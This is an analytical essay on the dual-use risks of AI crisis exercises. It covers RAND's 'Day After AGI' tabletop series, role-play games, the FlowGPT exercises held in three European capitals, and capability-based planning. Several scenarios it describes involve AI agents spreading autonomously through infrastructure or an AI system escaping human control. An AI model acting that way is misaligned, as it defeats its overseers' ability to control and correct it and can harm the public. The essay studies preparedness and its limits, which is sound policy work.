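# Dual-use risks of scenario and wargaming exercises about AI crises

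## What an AI crisis exercise is and how one is run

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency caused or driven by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, its misuse, or rivalry over the technology. Governments, research institutes and companies hold these exercises so that the people who would have to respond can practise making the hard decisions beforehand. A session may take two hours or a full day, and the organisers usually write an after-action report covering what the participants decided and what the organisers conclude.

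Some of what these exercises produce is dual-use, meaning that it can be used to protect or to harm. A group that works out how to survive an attack may also draft a plan for retaliating or striking first, and its list of weak defences could help an attacker as well as a government. How serious the risk is depends largely on the kind of exercise, since different kinds produce different material.

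### Telling the types apart

Practitioners use "game", "exercise" and "simulation" more or less interchangeably. RAND, the US policy research organisation behind many of these exercises, added to the confusion early. According to a book extract from Macmillan, its Cold War analysts dropped the word "war" and spoke of "crisis games" because of doubts about what it could mean to win a nuclear war. Most cases can be told apart by whether the players' choices change what happens next.

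Every type of exercise starts from a scenario, a described course of events that people use to think through decisions rather than to forecast. In scenario analysis, people write or discuss the scenario and draw conclusions without playing it out as a game. *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988) sketches a wide range of conflicts for the early 21st century. It was written after the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment asked RAND for scenarios that would broaden official games. More recently, for *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, spent a full day in spring 2025 working on scenarios with people from government, academia and business.

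A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants, often in assigned roles, respond to a scenario as it unfolds. The organisers set the timing of events, and the participants' advice does little or nothing to change the scenario.

In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next. Under the wargaming analyst Peter Perla's definition, recorded by the Naval Postgraduate School, the flow of events "shapes and is shaped by" the decisions of human players. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2023) similarly describes players who make decisions and then respond to the consequences. It distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real forces. Under NATO's wargaming handbook, a wargame should have decisions by players, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. Wargames usually have opposing sides, though Perla's wording allows for a single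 player against a computer.

A computer simulation, in the strict sense, has no players at all during a run. An analyst sets the rules and the starting values of a model and a program calculates the rest, so the analyst can change one value and run it again. (Researchers have lately put language models in the players' seats, which makes this last boundary less tidy than it was.)

Definitions of a wargame vary. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) includes any interactive event with human players immersed in a scenario and bound by rules, which would cover most tabletop exercises. A stricter definition, which requires opposing sides to respond to each other's moves, is more useful for judging risks because it separates exercises that reveal moves and countermoves from those that reveal only one side's plans before anyone responds.

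### The "Day After AGI" format

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) mention two in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. One defines AGI as an AI that could perform every intellectual task a human can, at human level or better; the other defines it by an AI's ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. They treated AGI as hypothetical, and the crises in their exercises do not all require it, since a less capable advanced AI can also cause serious problems.

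RAND runs the series because its team expects crises and incidents to drive policy on AGI. The effects of AGI may be so large, and are so hard to specify in advance, that the team doubts Washington will deal with them mainly by making policy ahead of time. If that is right, contingency planning is the useful preparation, and a rehearsal is an easy way to find out which plans are missing.

A run takes two hours and asks for no preparation, so the team can repeat it with many different groups. Ten to sixteen people take part, whom the organisers choose for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. In the Robot Insurgency runs they sat as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that prepares security advice for the US president, with a facilitator in the chair as National Security Advisor. The role-play is light. Whoever holds the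 Treasury seat represents the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real secretary, past or present. The story takes place 12 to 18 months ahead, and participants assume that politics and technology look much as they do today unless the briefing changes something. (Robot Insurgency opens in late 2025 or early 2026, rather nearer than that for runs that began in spring 2025, and a date that has since passed.)

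In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis, and participants can ask questions. Robot Insurgency begins with a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody is sure who carried out the attack. The facilitator then leads the group through its objectives, options and the likely consequences. The group starts with courses of action that the organisers have written and presented as the work of its fictional staffs.

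The second turn is set later, usually after the situation has worsened. In Robot Insurgency, a week has passed, and the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that act without human direction, carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide with no known motive. The committee gets this briefing whatever it recommended in the first turn, whether that was to mobilise against China or to wait for evidence. A Day After AGI exercise is therefore a tabletop exercise under the test above, although RAND has also called the series "games".

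At the end, the facilitator asks participants to judge their first-turn advice in hindsight. Some groups also backcast, which means working backwards from the crisis to what somebody could have done earlier to prevent or soften it.

Note-takers record the discussion with three headings in mind. Key issues are the judgements the group's decisions depended on, such as attribution (who or what caused the attack). Capabilities are the things participants wished they had. Playbooks are prepared steps for responding to a given kind of crisis. The note-takers also record needs that participants implied but didn't state, so the notes already include some interpretation. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare notes across runs and write the after-action report. Four runs of Robot Insurgency produced seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

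It is less clear what such lists reveal about a real government. The group figures that Smith and colleagues give add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials. The fourth run consisted entirely of officials, but nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. The report therefore largely records what analysts playing assigned roles thought the US government should want, rather than what it would do.

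### Nuclear and cyber ancestors

The name and much of the method come from exercises on nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four series that RAND ran for the US Air Force. One was about a Soviet Union that had lost central control of its arsenal, and the others were about the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. A total of 239 people took part in at least one exercise. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a decision memo at each of three steps. They started on "The Day Of", when the nuclear status quo changes in some critical way, and moved to "The Day After", when somebody has used a nuclear weapon. Then they went back months or years to "The Day Before" and asked which policies might have made the crisis less likely. The AI series keeps this third step as an optional backcast.

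The 1993 team considered a two-sided wargame, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, but decided against it. Each game might take a different course, which would make it harder to compare the resulting strategies, and running the games would distract the researchers from watching the players. A fixed script lets the organisers compare one group with another, but the opponent never reacts to anything a group does. Millot and colleagues picked their participants by hand and claimed no statistical weight for the results, only that they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington.

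In 1995 RAND applied the method to information warfare, roughly what people now call cyberwar. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs of an evolving exercise between January and June 1995. Senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries worked through a conflict set around 2000 that pitted Iran against the United States and its allies, with Saudi Arabia under threat. Much of the exercise would be familiar to a player of Robot Insurgency. Participants had to deal with attacks on domestic power, financial and transport systems, and they might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it.

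In one case from that series, the organisers' prepared menu of options included a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a minimum set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country functioning through a sophisticated attack. Participants found the idea very attractive, though they were unsure how anyone would achieve it, and the paper on the exercise went on to recommend a feasibility study. The exercise thus gave the organisers' own option the approval of senior officials. This option was defensive, but the same procedure could also be used to seek approval for an offensive one.

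The AI series has grown quickly. Rich Girven, who works on it at RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in the year to about October 2025, and more than 1,400 player hours (which fits two-hour sessions of thirteen or fourteen people). By August 2026 RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page put the total at "hundreds" of simulations, with no explanation of how RAND counts them. The published reports cover only part of this activity:

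- Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and a US company claims to have got there already.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten runs with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.
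- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, took the method to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members whose own government had backed the AI model that criminals were now exploiting.

### Role-play with rival teams

The other main type is longer and has opponents. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game they had tried at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants at each. Players take the parts of states, companies and other powerful bodies. A game has four to eight turns, each representing one or two years of AI development. In each turn, players negotiate, then choose some actions in public and some in secret. The facilitator decides the results, sometimes using a random number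 generator, and announces the new state of the world. At the end, everybody learns what happened in secret, and the group debates whether the facilitator judged the results correctly.

In the early, free-form games, almost everything depended on the facilitator's view of how AI and politics work, so a record of one of those games partly reflects that person's beliefs. Avin and colleagues later built a more structured version with eight fixed roles: a president and a defence chief each for China and the United States, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Tencent and Alphabet. Teams divide a limited supply of AI talent among projects and roll one die for each unit of talent they commit. A chart shows which technologies they must develop before they can move on to others. A running "world chaos" score tracks the damage AI does during the game, including the attention that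 hype draws away from other problems.

The game became Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge and has had its own charity since 2022. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, a standard session has four to twelve players, lasts about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years. The game has five versions for different audiences, including one for AI researchers and high-level decision-makers.

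This game meets the test for a wargame, with companies among the combatants. Avin and colleagues, drawing on the policy scholar Edward Parson, think role-play suits problems in which outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties and nobody can list the available choices beforehand. They also think conflict between players is useful because it pushes them towards surprising moves. To encourage such moves, they suggest that about one action in ten should be one the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. A transcript of such a game will therefore contain some odd and aggressive ideas by design, and a count of them would be a poor guide to how real governments behave.

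### What an exercise leaves behind

The session ends after a few hours, but most of what it produces remains. The scenario text is the easiest part to share. Smith and colleagues print theirs as a synopsis, while Millot and colleagues published a separate volume, mainly for educators and students, with the materials needed to run the nuclear exercises. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames.

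Option lists combine courses of action that organisers write beforehand with ideas that participants add under pressure. These lists can improve with use. Smith and colleagues suggest that later groups might receive ready-made playbooks to criticise, and after several rounds a rough idea could become something close to a working plan.

Exercises also produce records of decisions, including notes, memos and debriefs. These show what people in a given role preferred and why, and in a wargame they also show the response to those decisions. The records vary in how much they reveal about individuals. Millot and colleagues name their participants in an appendix, while Smith and colleagues describe theirs only by category.

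Lists of gaps are the product sponsors most obviously pay for. Each entry is both a case for spending money and a statement that something is missing. The missing capabilities can be offensive. In 1993, participants strongly favoured a US effort to develop conventional means of limiting the damage that a regional adversary's nuclear arsenal could do, and Millot and colleagues thought this would require offensive weapons as well as defences and surveillance.

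Finally, participants take away what they learn in an exercise. Avin and colleagues name training as one of the two main purposes of their game, and RAND's participants include serving officials who return to their jobs afterwards. Organisers can withhold a scenario or cut a paragraph from a report before publishing it, but they have no comparable control over what several hundred players remember.

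## How exercises are meant to avert harm, and how far they do

An exercise can reduce harm only if it leads somebody to change a plan, a law, a budget or their own behaviour before an AI system fails or an attacker misuses one. Organisers hope for several such changes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### From rehearsal to less harm

The most common claim is that exercises reveal powers and capabilities a government lacks. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning in five steps. An analyst picks a threat to national security, describes a plausible scenario for it, works out how the government could detect it, then how it could respond to or prevent it, and finally looks for what is missing. They did this on paper, without players, for three threats to the United States. In their scenario about an AI system escaping human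 control, some of the developer's employees are worried about what the company is building but do not know whom in government to tell. The paper's recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency.

Putting people in roles adds time pressure and disagreement. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven RAND games in which China exploits American anger about AI and jobs, first with an information campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also saw that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), Peter Huang, a participant in a simulated loss-of-control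 incident, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies he had faced. He also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all, which suggests that exercises may not produce a complete playbook.

Exercises also let people practise making decisions. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills to check that the response system works, with changes to the plans when it doesn't. Officials who have already argued about when to take an AI system offline should settle the question faster next time. But a two-hour tabletop exercise gives them practice only in deliberating. It doesn't test whether they can reach the right person in the middle of the night, or whether that person has the authority to act.

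For participants in an exercise, meeting the other people who would respond to a crisis may matter as much as the discussion. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has described how the response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 formed during those crises rather than before them. An exercise is a cheap way to start building such a network earlier. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives, from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to the Pentagon for half a day. According to the Army's own account, which EIN Presswire carried as *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, they worked on a future crisis in which an adversary's AI attacks Army networks faster than human defenders can react. Contacts made this way are useful only while both people stay in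 their jobs, so the exercise would need repeating.

Backcasting, or working backwards from the disaster, is the part of an exercise most directly aimed at prevention. Participants have just seen the consequences, so they have a specific event to prevent. However, the measures they identify may not prevent a real crisis that develops differently. Backcasting is also optional in RAND's AI series, so some groups practise only the response.

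Companies also run exercises, but their aims are more mixed. An Axios report, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams work through a range of scenarios and said the company does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. This might produce better laws, but it would also protect the companies, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the effort goes into each.

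### FlowGPT in three European capitals

Shamir and colleagues ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that are among the best tests of what senior officials gain from the format. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

The scenario centres on FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government has helped to fund and that criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first of two turns, the fifteen to twenty officials playing the cabinet have some leverage because they can press a company to restrict the model. They lose that leverage in the second turn, when a competing model appears with equal capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

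The officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had decided beforehand what pace and scale would make them a national emergency, so the groups spent time debating the question instead of responding. Acting against the developer was also painful because it meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. The cabinet could not test the model's risks itself and had to rely on the developer's account, which might be biased. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Participants also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat with only a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

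Their priorities follow closely from these difficulties. They wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, systematic reviews of cyber defences, and their own technical experts to evaluate models. They also wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations in the exercise were too slow. They thought governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

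Some of this comes from the script. Officials found it hard to act against a national champion because the organisers had written one into the scenario, and a cabinet facing a foreign company's model would have argued about something different. The trouble over thresholds is harder to attribute to the script, since it arose in three countries with different institutions and a government can check whether it has such a threshold. The exercises do not show that any of the three governments has since adopted one.

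### Preparing without a forecast

Every exercise rehearses a particular scenario, and preparing well for the wrong one can leave a government badly exposed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes how this happened in Britain, whose 2011 pandemic strategy was about influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an attitude summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that his department had been "overreliant on plans" and now thought more about flexible capabilities it could combine to suit the disease.

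Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, but experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and what will go wrong. The paper proposes setting likelihood aside and identifying the capabilities that would help in many different crises, as well as those a government could not do without in the worst ones. This is scenario analysis rather than an exercise, because it has no players, but it also aims to find what a government is missing.

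The first step is to build a library of scenarios in four threat classes. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no questions, called axes.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has the AI improved itself recursively? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
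| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, so each class should have eight scenarios. If several candidates fit the same combination, the team takes the most severe. The aim is to spread the scenarios out and to state openly how the team chose them. An American precedent shows why this matters. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios from which the US government derived its list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, and the list leaned the same way. (Four classes of eight should give 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues give 28 in one place and 29 in another, so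 some combinations seem to have gone unfilled.)

The second step is to list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use.

Raters then assess each capability in each scenario. They first look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. Then they answer yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time with no specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. Finally, they rate from one to three how much the capability would change the outcome and how much damage using it would do. Raters give their reasons before their scores.

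The last step turns the ratings into priorities by applying a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability $c$ earns a point for every scenario $s$ in which it is applicable ($A = 1$), at least partly effective ($E \geq 2$) and not severely damaging ($X \leq 2$):

$$\text{no-regret}(c) = \left|\{\, s : A_{c,s} = 1,\ E_{c,s} \geq 2,\ X_{c,s} \leq 2 \,\}\right|$$

A government can apply other rules to the same ratings. It might count only measures that would decide the outcome, or only those with no substitute in the most extreme scenarios, or, if it worries about misuse, only those that require state money and effort but don't endanger third parties. All scenarios carry equal weight. This avoids the need for a forecast, but, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, the choice of scenarios then acts as an implicit weighting.

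So far this is mostly a demonstration. In the pilot, the research team itself rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full matrix with 28 scenarios would need 1,820 ratings, even with only one per cell. The raters thought that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need advance preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If this result holds up, governments could start on both without first agreeing how much risk to accept. The order changed when the team counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and cutting off deployed AI systems in 32 per cent.

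Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so the whole response would fail if any one were missing. The definition of a necessary capability probably inflates this number. A capability counts as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it, so nearly anything early in a chain of actions qualifies.

A broad library of scenarios would give organisers a better basis than the news for choosing their next exercise. Exercises could in turn supplement the method's ratings, which assume a generally competent government and so cannot show whether a particular one has the capability in question. Running the scenario with that government's serving officials is one way to find out. Mengesha and colleagues think the benefits of exposing gaps in capability outweigh the dangers. They also suggest two inexpensive measures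 that need no further research: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

### What a few runs can establish

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) are sceptical of many wargames' results. The two, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, call a wargame "analytic" only if it is designed like a scientific experiment, with controlled variables, enough runs for statistics and a hypothesis to test. Most of the self-described analytic games they had reviewed did not meet this standard. The organisers had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for errors and biases, or run enough controls, meaning comparison games that show what happens without the factor under study.

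Exercises are hard to repeat under the same conditions, mostly for practical reasons. Senior people are expensive to gather, and organisers cannot control for differences in their careers and moods. Facilitators and judges differ as well. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares human experts with language models in a US–China wargame, also describes small samples and limited generalisability as known problems of wargaming.

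RAND's AI exercises are repeated more than most. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games run between June 2025 and February 2026, an average of about five per scenario. Repetition makes it less likely that a finding came from one eccentric player. Telling whether it came from the players' judgement or from the briefing they all received would require a comparison group with a different briefing. It is also hard to say whom the players in the Societal Warfare games represent, since they included law students, academics and RAND's own researchers as well as former federal officials.

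Defenders of these games reasonably reply that many of them are meant to explore possibilities rather than predict. League and Dawson accept that exploratory and teaching games are useful. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue that scenarios need to be plausible, not certain.

Sample size hardly matters when an exercise is used to find gaps, because the game only has to raise the question. If a player asks who can legally order a data centre to shut down and nobody in the room knows, one run is enough. A lawyer can then look up the answer in the statutes, so the evidence doesn't have to come from the game.

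The reply is much weaker when a report moves from what is missing to what players preferred, which capability matters most or how a government would behave. A handful of uncontrolled sessions cannot support such claims about frequency or importance. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. People who have come to manage a crisis want to do something about it. A wish list from such a session may therefore overstate how much a real cabinet would want to act, and misrepresent which capabilities it would want to use.

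### The record in real emergencies

No published study seems to link an AI crisis exercise to better performance in a real AI crisis. This is not very surprising, because RAND's series is less than two years old and a good study would need a crisis that resembled a recent exercise and involved enough people who had attended it and enough who had not. There is some evidence that exercises lead to action. The Army's first AI tabletop, for about 15 chief executives in September 2025, led to a programme called Project ARIA, which covers AI tools for front-line units, budgeting and supply chains. The head of Army Cyber Command took 19 points for reflection and improvement from the second exercise. Neither outcome shows whether the Army would now cope better with an attack.

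The best evidence comes from terrorist attacks rather than AI crises. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Two months earlier, the city's health services had held two large exercises: Elsa, a tabletop exercise for 108 people, and Socrates, a real-time operational exercise about a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them to the Arena bombing, and interviewed 21.

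The interviewees gave a believable account of how the exercises helped. Both exercises had tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. The plan was still in development on the night of the attack, and one interviewee thought managers would not have dared to use it without the results from Socrates. Another recalled keeping operating theatres free for head injuries, a step they had not known to take before the exercise.

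The survey results are weaker. The 36 respondents who had attended an exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did (3.61 against 3.06), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own performance, the clarity of their roles or their organisations' coordination. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 (86 per cent) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 (38 per cent) who had attended Elsa, a tabletop exercise. Three of those five had also attended Socrates. Thirteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is a concern for AI preparedness, which relies heavily on tabletop exercises.

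The evidence that the exercises improved the response is weaker than the "strong objective evidence" Skryabina and colleagues claim. The respondents chose to take part and reported on themselves, and nobody compared patients' outcomes with what they would have been without the exercises. Three of the researchers worked in Public Health England's emergency response department at the time of the exercises, though not on the teams that ran them. The two-month gap made the study possible but leaves open whether the benefit would have lasted a year.

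The same attack also shows that an exercise can find a weakness without averting the harm. In May 2016 the police rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack on a Manchester shopping centre in an exercise called Winchester Accord. The force duty officer, the inspector who takes charge in the first stages of such an incident, was overwhelmed. A year later, during the Arena attack, the duty officer was overwhelmed again. The chairman of the public inquiry, Sir John Saunders, called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*. Greater Manchester Police admitted in 2022 that they had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises.

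Whether an exercise helps can also depend on luck. In December 2019, South Korean disease experts held a tabletop exercise about a novel coronavirus and worked out how to identify and test for it. They used those methods when the first suspected Covid-19 patient appeared on 20 January. Lee Sang-won, who led the drill, told Reuters that it had saved much time, but he called the match between scenario and reality "blind luck" (report carried by RNZ, 2020).

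Even without a real emergency, researchers can measure whether people get better at exercises. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports that four Swiss hospital pharmacies completed 69 per cent of the expected actions in a first drill and 84 per cent in a second, at least four months later. The time they took to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The improvement is encouraging, but some of it may come from familiarity with drills. There is also no agreement on how to judge an exercise, and according to *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, research has yet to establish whether the usual assessment methods work.

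On this record, an exercise seems most likely to help when it is recent, resembles the real event and leads somebody to fix what it finds. Organisers can influence the timing and the follow-up much more easily than the resemblance, and the follow-up is also where Britain failed before Covid-19. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in 2016, found that the country's preparedness for a severe pandemic was "not currently sufficient". Yet Peters reports in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* that the Covid-19 inquiry heard central government had kept the lessons from local authorities. In *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry therefore recommends that, unless national security prevents it, governments publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months of its end. It also recommends that they publish a separate plan for acting on the lessons.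 AI crisis exercises will often raise the national security exception, because weaknesses that local authorities need to know about may also be useful to an attacker.

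## What it means to call an exercise dual-use

Nuclear and life-science researchers had to deal with knowledge that can both protect and harm long before AI crisis exercises existed. Both fields call such knowledge dual-use, but they mean slightly different things by the term.

### Nuclear plants and pathogens

In nuclear policy, "dual-use" describes the technology itself. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, link this sense to the European Commission's definition of dual-use goods, which covers items with "both civil and military purposes". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 study for the US representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, described work on peaceful atomic energy and work on bombs as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country that promised not to build bombs could therefore keep much of what it would need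 to break the promise, and its neighbours would have only its word to rely on. The study concluded that inspection alone could not solve this, partly because it would require so many inspectors. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, might need 300.

In the life sciences, the term has more to do with who uses the knowledge and for what. A 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report, which Harris and colleagues quote, describes a dilemma in which people can use the same technologies "legitimately for human betterment" or misuse them for bioterrorism. Some definitions also cover accidents. The World Health Organization's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* includes research that people might misuse "either inadvertently or deliberately".

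A useful definition of dual-use needs a threshold, because nearly any knowledge can help somebody do harm. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans argues that policymakers should instead treat all research as dual-use, because new threats are most likely to come from the areas of science that get the least security attention. This is a good reason to stay alert, but a label that applies to all research doesn't help an organiser decide which report to withhold.

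US rules for biology did set a threshold. The definition in the Federal Register (2014) covered knowledge that somebody could "directly" misapply. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) more precisely covered results that somebody could misapply to pose a significant threat "with no, or only minor, modification". Relevant experts also had to see more than a trivial likelihood of this, which ruled out outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

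The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has replaced that policy and does not define dual use. It lists information hazards, meaning risks of harm from spreading true information, among the possible serious consequences of research. But it does not prohibit purely computational work unless that work involves a country, institution or person of concern to the government. The 2024 wording is the better model for exercises because they produce information rather than germs.

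### From crowds to crises

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, apply the idea to simulations in which language models play the members of a population. One of their examples simulates the crowd at a large event. Emergency planners could use it to find blind spots and improve evacuation, while an attacker could use it to work out how to cause as much disruption and harm as possible. In their other example, a model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or a harsher deportation campaign. The technology is the same for both uses, and Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of power between the institutions using the model and the people it represents.

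Both examples are hypothetical, but something close to the crowd case has happened in drug research. Evans recounts that researchers at a US pharmaceutical company had built models that predict whether a molecule is toxic. After a security conference asked them to speak about misuse, they set the models to look for more toxicity instead of less. In under six hours they had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, but the search took very little extra work.

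It was so easy because the company had a working model, and users can ask such a model questions that its makers never considered. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a hypothetical single large city simulation that serves city governments, hospitals and businesses, and calls for safeguards against "bad actors" who might use such tools to model war or voter manipulation. Most AI crisis exercises leave no such model behind. Someone who reads an after-action report gets only the options and weaknesses recorded in it, and must work out any others alone.

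Nobody seems to have defined a dual-use exercise, but the American wording of 2024 is easy to adapt. An AI crisis exercise is dual-use if its organisers run it for a protective purpose and relevant experts would see more than a trivial likelihood that somebody could use what it produces, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. "What it produces" includes what participants learn as well as the written materials. The definition does not settle whether an exercise should go ahead, since plenty of dual-use research is well worth doing and the same is probably true of exercises.

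### Misuse, error and misreading

The sponsor, the body that commissions an exercise, can misuse it. A defence ministry might take a list of options that players wrote to survive a crisis and use it to retaliate against the country it holds responsible, or to strike pre-emptively because it thinks an attack or a decisive gain by a rival is close. Outsiders, such as criminal gangs or hostile states, can also misuse the scenario or the findings to cause a crisis or profit from one.

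The outsider has to obtain the product, whereas the sponsor has it from the start. Secrecy may therefore stop an outsider but not the sponsor. It may even make the sponsor's misuse easier, because fewer people see the plan and object to it.

An exercise can also do harm by being wrong. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a game that begins with China fully mobilised and committed to war and with American forces out of position. China always wins, and the players come away with flawed observations. More elaborate modelling may not help, because it can hide assumptions deep in code and give the results an illusion of precision, according to a commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks. Another commentary, in Defense One (2025), describes a "dangerous mirage of knowledge" in games where AI impersonates an enemy's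 decision-makers. An official who acts on a misleading result may do great damage while trying to protect people.

Luo and colleagues distinguish this kind of honest error from misuse. The same distinction is useful for exercises because better evidence and more testing reduce error but can make misuse worse. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) acknowledges that more accurate simulations could increase the risk of misuse. For example, an attacker gains little from a crowd model that predicts the wrong exit. Error and misuse can still occur together, for instance when a badly designed game makes a first strike look low-risk and the sponsor then adopts the plan.

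A rival government may also mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. This could happen even if the exercise's contents were harmless and nobody used its product. Such a misreading therefore falls outside the definition of dual use, though it may be just as dangerous.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a dual-use exercise rests on four premises:

1. Exploring an AI crisis requires people to model attacks and weak points.
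2. The product would help someone who wants to strike.
3. That person can get the product and would not otherwise have what it contains.
4. The added harm exceeds the protection gained.

If all four hold, the organisers should not run the exercise, or should not release what it produces, in that form. How far they hold varies greatly with the exercise and with who might misuse it.

Organisers can often explore a crisis without modelling the attack in detail. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, the attack has already happened before play begins. Mengesha and colleagues' capability lists likewise start from the actions a government might need to take. Weak points are much harder to leave out, because finding them is a large part of what sponsors pay for. In a wargame with opposing sides, someone also has to choose the attacks.

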